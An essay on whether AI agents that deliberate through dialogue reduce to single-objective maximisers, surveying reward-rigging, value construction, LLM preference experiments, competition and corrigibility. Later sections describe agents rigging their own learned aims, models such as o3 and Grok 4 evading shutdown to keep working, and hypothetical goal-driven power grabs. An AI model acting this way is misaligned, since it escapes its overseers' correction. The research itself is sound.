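Agents can also have reason to hasten a change in their aims. Imagine someone who wants to be fit and values a year of regular running at 6, but knows from experience that they will give up within a week because they hate it. They would pay up to 6 to join a club that was sure to make them love running, because acquiring this new aim would serve their present one.

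Both the runner and the planner act on their present values, and we can predict from those values what each will give up. An agent that accepted or refused every change of aim by its present values would still be maximising a function fixed in advance, however often its aims changed. The as-if claim fails for dialogue only if dialogue sometimes changes an agent's aim in a way the agent would not have chosen under its old aim.

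### Choosing whom to ask

Designers could avoid this resistance by making the agent judge its success by whatever aim it ends up with. The agent then has no reason to protect its present aim, but it has a reason to prefer future aims that are easier to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whichever aim that parent names. Success is easier in banking, so the child will score 10 if the aim is to become a banker and only 1 if it is to become a doctor. The child can ask just one parent, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest score will therefore ask the mother. Because the child already knows both answers, choosing which parent to ask is choosing an aim, even though it looks like seeking advice.

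Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever aim the child adopts.

| Parent asked | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Aim adopted | Score by that aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either aim, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. The child is maximising a definite quantity, yet follows a strategy that is dominated under both aims.

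Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can alter the average reward function that it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the world determines which reward function is right, or the odds of each, and the history is only evidence about the world. In symbols, with μ standing for the different ways the world might be,

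P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The same question to a parent can fall under either heading, depending on what the child expects to hear.

| What the child expects | What choosing a parent does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Settles the aim | Riggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Leaves the odds even, but settles the aim if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
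| Parents agree, with even odds of either answer | Nothing, since both report the same fact | Uninfluenceable |

An agent can still manipulate a process that nobody can rig, if it can influence that process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally aims for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to aim for the other side to win instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so it cannot rig the process. It will still make the arrangement, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

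Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. A banker scored 10 for reaching the money, a doctor scored 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracted 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to her first and then to the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 if the agent had already counted as a banker, but it only counted as one after someone told it so.

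When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Its aim remained an even mixture of the two careers until it asked, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that mixed aim. Judged by the doctor aim, which both parents would have given it, the agent scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. An agent like this is a poor partner for an inquiry, because it can keep a convenient aim by not asking.

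These agents do maximise a single function over complete histories, which scores each history by whatever aims that history produced:

U(h) = Σ P(R | h) R(h).

This function is more informative than the 1-or-0 function because it predicts, before anyone has spoken, which parent the agent will approach. But it gives no fixed ranking of careers, since taking the money scores well after one conversation and badly after another. It therefore falls short of an as-if collapse.

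### Whether preventing rigging brings back a fixed aim

One remedy is to tie the aim to a conversation that the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward appears in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea on the grid by making the agent's aim whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The agent stopped asking questions whose answers it knew, and it went to the stethoscope when she would have recommended that.

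The remedy also turns the dialogue back into learning, because what the envelope would have contained is a hypothetical fact, and anything the agent hears is only evidence about it.

More generally, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both for an agent that maximises expected reward. If the agent cannot shift the expected result of the dialogue, it acts as though it were learning about something fixed.

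The fixed objective may be very odd. Take the child who thinks all four pairs of answers equally likely, and write B and D for the banker's and doctor's reward functions. In one equivalent learning process, the right aim is 1½B − ½D if both parents would say "banker", and ½B + ½D if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, so the child averages these two aims and gets exactly B. But nobody in the family believes that a child whose parents both favour banking should count success as a doctor as a loss. The theorem supplies an as-if objective that none of the participants need hold or even recognise.

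Open-ended dialogue therefore seems to face a dilemma. If an agent's choice of what to say can alter the aim it expects to end up with, the process is riggable. If it can't, a fixed aim explains the agent's behaviour equally well. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so to prevent rigging, people must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. That is hard to do when the conversation is partly meant to raise things nobody has thought of.

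But both halves of the dilemma concern an agent that picks what to say to maximise expected reward. A participant can instead follow the rules of the discussion, for example by asking "why?" whenever a claim lacks a reason. A dialogue between such participants could be riggable in the formal sense without anyone rigging it. The rules will be hard to maintain, however, if a participant gets credit for satisfying whatever aim emerges, because it then has the same motive as the child who asked the mother.

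### Preferences made out of reasons

Assistance games assume that people already have an aim for the machine to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that this is generally true. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the results vary with context and over time. A resident who has to rank the park against the library may think of summer afternoons or of children learning to read, and may never have weighed the two against each other.

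Many systems that learn from people's choices cannot represent this. They assume that a person chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U is a fixed utility function and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. They must therefore treat whatever the person does as evidence about U or as noise. The small-improvement test showed why such a model cannot reproduce a gap like the town adviser's.

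Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject expected utility as the standard of rationality. It requires an agent's preferences to be coherent, but it provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable or how reasons should shape them. Someone whose values become better founded during a conversation has made no progress by this standard if the old values were equally coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms.

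A defender of maximising can accept much of this and point out that an assistant whose role is settled still has decisions to make, such as when to interrupt people with questions. Comparing the expected benefit of a question with the disruption seems a sensible way to decide. Zhi-Xuan co-authored the work on the clarifying assistant, which does this. The two positions are compatible, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. But if expected value can guide so much within a role, the disagreement narrows to who defines the role and how people may revise it.

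Wang (2025) raises a different difficulty in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The norms of a role can leave options unranked, just as preferences can. An assistant that ought to be both frank and kind may find that neither of two replies is better overall. Wang also expects preference data to remain important, partly because it is abundant and partly because the alternatives rely more on experts and are less democratic. The point about norms is correct, but it doesn't show that the aim is fixed after all. A negotiated standard needn't rank every pair of options if it includes a procedure for those it leaves unranked, such as consulting the people concerned.

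### Choices settled by commitment

Ruth Chang, the philosopher behind the non-forcing money pump, gives a more specific account of what consulting people would achieve. According to *Hard Choices* (2017), hard choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* gives the examples of choosing whether to become a physician or an architect, and whether to live in the city or the country. Chang holds that when options are on a par, something about the options themselves always rules out tossing a coin, which would not be so if the difficulty were ignorance or if the options could not be compared at all. A machine facing a hard choice should therefore identify it as one, stop, and wait for people to decide.

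*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports a talk in which Chang said that people can respond to a hard choice by committing or by drifting. Someone choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry can commit wholeheartedly to a life with Harry, and so make him the best partner for them. Someone else might drift into a relationship with Harry, choosing him deliberately but without that commitment, and for them he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

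In an assistance game, a resident who says "the library" is reporting something that was true before the question, whereas on Chang's view the answer itself may make the library the better option. On the first account, a program that is 95% sure which room the resident wants should book it without asking. Now suppose a machine is 95% sure that the residents would commit to the library if it gave them the choice. If their commitment would add value that the library does not yet have, the machine should ask them however good its forecast is, because building the library on the forecast alone would leave that value out.

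We could try to put the commitment into a utility function that gives 1 to whichever project the residents commit to. A machine maximising this function would hold a meeting, but for the choice between the park and the library, this is the same 1-or-0 function as before. After the residents commit, an ordinary objective may fit. If they commit to learning, and from then on give it a fixed share of more than 4/7 of the weight, a single function ranks all three projects with the library first. As with the committee's contract, the as-if description becomes accurate only after the dialogue has settled something.

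In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that this distortion becomes misalignment when machines act on it at scale. The McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, a notice of a lecture by Chang, reports that work is under way on systems that recognise hard choices, using both symbolic programs and language models.

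Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, and that present AI agents cannot identify them, but thinks Chang's proposal lacks justification. Ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and few people have objected. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to the driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang also complains that Chang doesn't say which systems the proposal covers, since an advanced language model can readily generate text calling a choice hard and explaining why. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

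Wang thinks part of the problem is technical. Many systems combine their objectives into one weighted score, which leaves no gaps in the ranking to find. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives. Such a list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though choosing between them is not hard. Wang suggests giving the machine several scoring functions with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. The town's range of weights on health already works this way.

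Identifying a hard choice does not resolve it. Wang counts a choice as resolved only when the agent has gone from having no preference to having one, through deliberation that changes its objectives. Tossing a coin, or discarding all but one of the scoring functions, would produce a decision without resolving the choice. Wang thinks no known technology lets machines revise their objectives as people do, and is undecided about whether anyone should develop one. It might be useful where there is no time to consult people and a random choice seems wrong. But it would make a machine's objectives harder to track, and people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

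A more fundamental reply to Chang is that hard choices are hard only because people don't know what they want. In that case, the residents would be discovering what they wanted when they committed, and the assistance game would describe this correctly. Wang rejects this view, which few philosophers hold, but explains why a record of choices can't refute it. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it, and the booking looks the same in each case. The earlier test of varying the conversation while keeping the facts the same would be more informative, because a preference the residents had only discovered should not depend on which meeting they attended.

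If it does depend on the meeting, whoever arranges the meeting has some power over the result. Suppose the residents would commit to whichever project they saw first. A machine that decides when a choice is hard and in what order to present the options could then steer them as surely as the child steered the outcome by picking a parent. Putting people in charge of hard choices protects them from this only if the machine has nothing to gain from one commitment rather than another.

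## Whether training and competition favour a single objective

No theorem requires a capable agent to have a single objective, but practical pressures may still lead it to have one. If a system keeps giving up resources for things it could have had without giving up any, its designer has a reason to fix it, competitors may drive it out, and the system may have a reason to change itself. AI Impacts calls this pressure a "coherence force" and thinks it exists but may often be too weak to matter.

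### What the pressure depends on

According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform its own inconsistent preferences only if it detects the inconsistency, which is hard if its preferences aren't written down anywhere. The likely losses also have to be large enough to deserve its attention. The agent has to see those losses as a reason to change, rather than conclude that a series of trades must be good because each trade is. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences. Developers can make the change for it, but they mainly want the system to share their preferences, so it is unclear whether they have any further reason to make it consistent.

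An agent that does reform will probably end up close to where it started. In AI Impacts' example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve, and unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

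*Math for AI safety* describes two routes to a single objective that don't require the agent to notice anything. Competition may remove agents that lose by trading in circles, and reinforcement learning builds an explicit objective into training by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. But trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Training on a single reward therefore doesn't establish collapse in the internal sense.

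Systems that learn rewards from people's choices often assume a single scale too. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response its own score and so rules out cyclic preferences. A group that votes by majority can have such preferences, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent them. The single scale here comes from the method, not from anyone's losses. Developers could use more general models, which score pairs of responses and can represent cycles.

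The pressure argument works only if the losses occur in practice and filling the gaps in a system's preferences is the easiest way to prevent them. The first condition is doubtful because Bales's company boards vote by majority and still survive in competitive markets. The second is doubtful for an agent that can keep a record of what it has turned down, because Thornley's policy then prevents the losses without filling the gaps. Cycles have no such easy remedy, because the agent would have to act against a preference it still holds. We should therefore expect training and competition to remove cycles more reliably than gaps.

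Some early evidence suggests that language models would remove cycles in their own choices. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, searched the answers for cycles, and asked each model whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and always chose to remove the one it was shown, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it. But the models did not find the cycles themselves, and they only stated what they would do.

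### Fitting one function to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models have a single utility function. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required them to answer "A" or "B" to say which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

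They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, such that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted choices that the researchers had held back. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also valued lotteries more nearly at the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

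A function fitted to some of the models' choices predicted others, which is evidence for collapse in the as-if sense. Probes could also recover the utilities from the models' internal activity. That is relevant to collapse in the internal sense, though a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

The method is poorly suited to finding gaps because it treats them as noise. Suppose we fit the formula to the town's projects and get an average of 1 for the park and 0 for both the reduced park and the library, with a variance of 0.1 for each version of the park and 25 for the library. The formula then predicts that the adviser will choose the park over the reduced park 99% of the time, the park over the library 58% of the time, and the reduced park over the library 50% of the time. An adviser that picks at random whenever it has no ranking would choose in nearly the same way. High accuracy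 on held-back choices suggests that such toss-ups were uncommon, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" may also choose consistently between options it can't rank.

The answer format can greatly affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared countries in every possible pair, with and without a neutral answer. A hierarchy similar to the one Mazeika and colleagues found appeared when the models were not offered a neutral answer, and the paper treats this as a limitation of extracting preferences by forced choice.

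### Whether the preferences motivate anything

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of outcome, three about saving lives and one about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

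They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The researchers compared work done for outcomes in the top third of the model's ranking with work done for those in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair and were not told which was which. The researchers also used this method to compare other changes to the instructions.

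| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the work with the change |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since they did when someone urged them to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models also wrote worse for harmful causes, so outcomes could affect quality. But whether a model ranked an outcome higher or lower had no detectable effect on the quality of its work.

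The replication therefore supports an as-if description of choices between "A" and "B", but that description fails to predict what the same models do in another setting. The replication also counts against the internal sense, at least against the idea that the fitted utilities represent goals the models pursue whenever they can. It does not rule out the weaker internal claim that a model computes something like a utility when asked to compare two outcomes but does not use it otherwise.

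### Wording, order and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar utilities when the questions were in another language, had different option labels, or followed long passages of programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across these changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for investment choices. The models it studied were coherent about the economic content, but gave different weights to identical portfolios when the portfolios' labels or positions changed.

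The two findings are compatible. Averaging over both orders removes most of the effect of order before anyone fits a utility function, so one function may describe the averages well. A person who asks once gets the answer for only one order, and that answer may not fit the function.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such effects explain all the inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and four wordings.

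The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 70% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

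Not every violation of this condition counts against Mazeika and colleagues. Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the noise is the same for every option, whereas the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets it vary. The utilities we invented for the town also break the condition, because the park beats the reduced park 99% of the time and the reduced park ties with the library, but the park beats the library only 58% of the time. A cycle like the one with the athlete is more damaging. Under either approach, the option with the higher average utility must win most of the time, so no choice of averages can produce a cycle.

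Chawla and colleagues propose that these models contain a "parliament of thoughts", a mixture of several internally consistent rankings. A ranking picked at random, according to its weight, settles each comparison. This can produce a cycle, as the committee that paid to go round in circles shows. If we pick one of its three members' rankings at random each time, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

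This counts against the as-if sense for the models concerned, though the size of the effect varies. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, where the people in the comparison data needed about three, but it needed about three for jokes. Some of the extra rankings reflect confusion rather than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues don't claim to have found the rankings inside the models, and they accept that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. The members of their parliament also take turns rather than debate.

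A model that ranks options consistently may still be inconsistent about how much they are worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked what the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If one flight is worth $400 and another $300, the second answer should reflect that $100 difference. The answers persistently disagreed, especially between the two kinds of question, even though the researchers allowed each item to have any dollar value. The as-if claim fails here for the model's judgements about another person's preferences, which are the kind an assistant would rely on.

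Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that cycles follow from how language models work. A model picks the words most likely to follow a prompt, which differs from picking the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether A is true, 40% when asked whether B is true, and 80% when asked whether either is. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will say no to A and to B but yes to "A or B". Similarly, a model that gave each of the committee's three rankings the same probability of being right would give cyclic answers.

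Goldstein assumes the model is uncertain about which preferences are right, so the argument doesn't apply to a model that is confident in one ranking. Such confidence may explain why cycles were rare in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested. Goldstein also allows that a model may escape the problem within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. If so, the agent that avoids losses may be the conversation rather than the model, and a new conversation may start with different preferences.

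### Whether debate does anything that voting cannot

Other experiments test whether exchanging reasons changes the result at all. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small language model answer questions, then read one another's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. They compared a majority vote on the revised answers with one on the original answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions, using the best of nine debate formats.

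| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Much of Qwen's shortfall came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debates scored between 43% and 84%. On most other tasks the two methods had similar scores.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose each copy starts with three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right. Each copy then adds one unit for each answer it reads, so on average it has six units out of ten in the right answer, which is still 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same as long as each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents whose answers it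 reads.

In this model, the agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Later work studies agents that can tell good answers from bad ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if the agents state their confidence and that confidence tracks whether they are correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result for agents trained to criticise what they read, provided their criticisms tend to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside a 2025 theorem that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also finds departures from the neutral pattern, and suggests that a shortage of good initial proposals limits what debate can add.

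Model size may also matter. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that reaching consensus through debate generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters. Voting did better for models with about 8 billion, which tended to adopt whichever view was dominant. Choi and colleagues found no such advantage for debate with a 32-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that, for small models with the same budget, voting was at least as accurate as debate and took less time. A developer who only wants correct answers from small models therefore has a reason to use voting instead of debate.

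These experiments provide little evidence about collapse, because nearly all their questions have a correct answer fixed in advance. Cox describes such debates as pursuing a monological goal by multi-agent means. If debate turned out to be equivalent to voting, this would bear on the as-if sense, but it wouldn't supply a utility function, since majority voting can produce cycles. Testing whether dialogue changes an aim would require questions on which the participants can revise what counts as a good answer.

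### Cooperation against maximisers

Competition may also favour maximisers for reasons unrelated to money pumps. In a published conversation with an AI safety researcher known as Plex, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, accepted that by default a maximising agent beats one that settles for "good enough", but thought that a closer form of cooperation might survive against maximisers.

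In Plex's account, influence compounds because an agent that sees further ahead can steer towards situations that give it still more control. Among many powerful AI systems, those that use fewer resources to look after people will have more left for competing, so they will gradually displace the others. A rule that each system must support a certain number of people would only lead systems to meet it with as few resources as possible. Companies and individuals would speed this up by handing over decisions one at a time, because each handover is convenient and profitable. Anyone who cheats on an agreement to keep systems limited can hide the cheating with less effort than others need to detect it.

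Tang's mechanism starts with communities, each with AI systems that serve only that community and help its members work out agreements they can all live with. Communities would then join into larger ones, much as cells absorbed the ancestors of mitochondria and made them working parts. Technology that favours defence would protect the early communities. Once enough of the major players had adopted the same norms, those players could police the rest. Tang hoped that building unlimited AI systems would come to seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a chemical that damages the ozone layer.

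Plex replied that Freon had reasonably good substitutes and was easy to give up, whereas nobody has held back a technology as important to economies and armies as AI. Tang answered that the Montreal Protocol had committed countries to phasing out such chemicals before alternatives were commercially viable, which pushed companies to develop them. Plex doubted that promises of restraint would stop everyone from building unlimited systems, since these would outcompete limited ones. Tang also suggested public measures of how communities were faring, so that people would notice if AI systems started to work against them. Plex thought this would help for a while, until the systems became good enough at improving the measures without improving anyone's life. Both agreed that some stable arrangement was needed at the top to prevent the worst outcomes while leaving room for variety below. Plex still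 expected building one to require a general theory of how to keep AI systems' values stable as they become more capable.

Plex's argument is more worrying than the one from money pumps, but it supports a different conclusion, that competition selects for agents that seek influence. A system with a perfectly consistent utility function that gave great weight to human welfare would lose this competition too, because it would spend resources on people. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could do well if those gaps never got in the way of acquiring power. Tang's proposal depends on enforcement, as the contract between the town's committee members did. Dialogical systems needn't outcompete maximisers one by one if the major players can punish those who break the rules, but without that enforcement, making dialogical systems harder to exploit won't be enough to protect them.

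## What a collapse would mean for safety

If the collapse claim is true, every capable dialogical system chooses as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function. A utility function alone does not lead a system to resist being switched off or to gather power, although many writers on AI safety, from Omohundro onwards, have expected maximisers to do both. Shah's twitching robot has a utility function, and it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it.

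### From a utility function to a dangerous one

A dangerous utility function needs further properties. It must score the state of the world rather than the agent's own conduct, and it must cover outcomes far in the future and well beyond the current task. The agent must also always have something to gain from more resources.

A function that scores conduct is easy to write. Suppose a trading program maximises only profit and breaks the law when that increases profit. A second program could maximise a function that gives 1 for copying the first program when it would act legally and for making no trades otherwise. The second program is also a maximiser, but no profit is large enough to make it trade illegally. Its function resembles the 1-or-0 construction, except that a designer has written it down in advance, so we can use it to predict something about what the program will do.

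Chess programs show how a function can be limited in scope. They play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves, so they never evaluate other ways to win, such as breaking into an opponent's computer.

The last property is harder to avoid, because even a limited goal can justify extreme measures. Suppose a program scores 1 if a particular house is still standing in fifty years and 0 if it isn't. Its score can't exceed 1, but a guard might raise the chance of success from 97% to 98%, a flood barrier might raise it to 99%, and control of the local council might raise it further. A program that gives no weight to the downsides of these measures will take all of them.

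Someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries can accept these examples and reply that the danger depends on which agents people will build, not on the theorem. Those agents may well care about the state of the world, because agents that do are easier to train and more competitive. AI systems that design their own successors might also remove any limits that got in their way.

The point about training is somewhat persuasive. A bank can measure a trading program's profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train an unrestricted trader first and then train a second program to imitate its legal behaviour. At a rough guess, this would double the cost, and it works only if the unrestricted trader is too weak to do serious harm during training. The MONA method avoids the need to train an unrestricted trader by rewarding an agent for its immediate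 results and for an overseer's approval of its actions, but not for what happens later.

The point about competition is weaker while people still supervise these systems. Companies don't want a program that might lose all their data in pursuit of a goal, so they have commercial reasons to limit what it can do. Those reasons weaken as people hand over broader tasks. The point about successors depends largely on how an AI system regards the limits its developers trained into it. Nobody knows whether it would resent them, as people resent having to get a form signed, or accept them, as most people accept having to be kind to their partners. These are questions about engineering and economics, which the argument from avoiding losses doesn't help to answer.

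### Counting the functions that favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to show that most utility functions lead to shutdown resistance, so a designer would need luck to get a safe one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. If each room has three places where the agent could settle, and all six places and shutdown are equally likely to be the best outcome, shutdown is best only one time in seven. Agents tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their other options.

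Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply similar reasoning to agents in situations unlike any in their training. Suppose shutting down earns a reward of 10 once, while another state earns 1 on each visit, and all future visits together are worth five times a single visit. Shutdown then wins by 10 to 5, but if we swap the two rewards, staying on wins by 50 to 1. A swap doesn't always turn a win for staying on into a win for shutdown. If shutdown earns 4 and each visit earns 3, staying on wins by 15 to 4, and after a swap it still wins, by 20 to 3. With four such states to return to, shutdown can be best only if it has the highest of the five rewards, so at most one in five arrangements of the rewards favours it.

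The conclusion depends on treating every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Thorstad also points out that agents can have several goals. Staying on may serve one of them, but if it led to a catastrophe, it would frustrate any goal that involves human welfare. To conclude that shutdown resistance would lead to catastrophe, we would have to assume that the agent gives such goals little or no weight.

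Thorstad's account of the experimental evidence is also cautious. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

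This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority. That is somewhat reassuring, although confusion can still lead a system to disable its off switch. Benavoli and colleagues note that most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. This is harder to explain as confusion, because the system prompt normally outranks what a user types.

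### Indifference on a knife edge

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Thornley's narrower "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

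An expected utility maximiser has trouble with the second requirement. Let U be the agent's expected utility if nobody presses the button, and P its expected utility if somebody does. If the agent can reduce the chance of a press from g to f, it gains

(g − f)(U − P).

This is zero only if U and P are exactly equal. If both are 10, the agent gains nothing by reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If good news then raises U to 10.5, the agent will give up as much as 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of utility to make that reduction. If bad news instead lowers U to 9.5, it will give up as much as the same amount to raise the chance of a press from 50% to 90%. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that results like this follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown.

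Thornley proved a similar theorem from weaker assumptions. It assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from its later choices, and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thornley also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent with complete preferences can lack both only if it is exactly indifferent, and any slight improvement to either outcome breaks that indifference.

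Armstrong proposes adding a correction to the agent's utility that rises or falls as the agent learns, so that being shut down is always worth exactly as much as continuing. Thornley objects that this agent behaves as though it were certain nobody will shut it down. It has no reason to keep the shutdown button working, and it will start long projects even when it is almost sure to be stopped before they yield any benefit.

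Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out the most important part of the situation, which is that somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs, since people who urgently ask for a shutdown probably have a reason. It can also change the agent's options, because continuing after a request is different from continuing when nobody has objected. An agent that cares about people's wishes may therefore stop willingly.

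This is a good reply if the agent already cares about those wishes. But an off switch is most needed when training has failed to make it care. The argument from evidence also has the limit described earlier under fully updated deference. If the agent should continue under every hypothesis it considers, a request to stop can't change its decision.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

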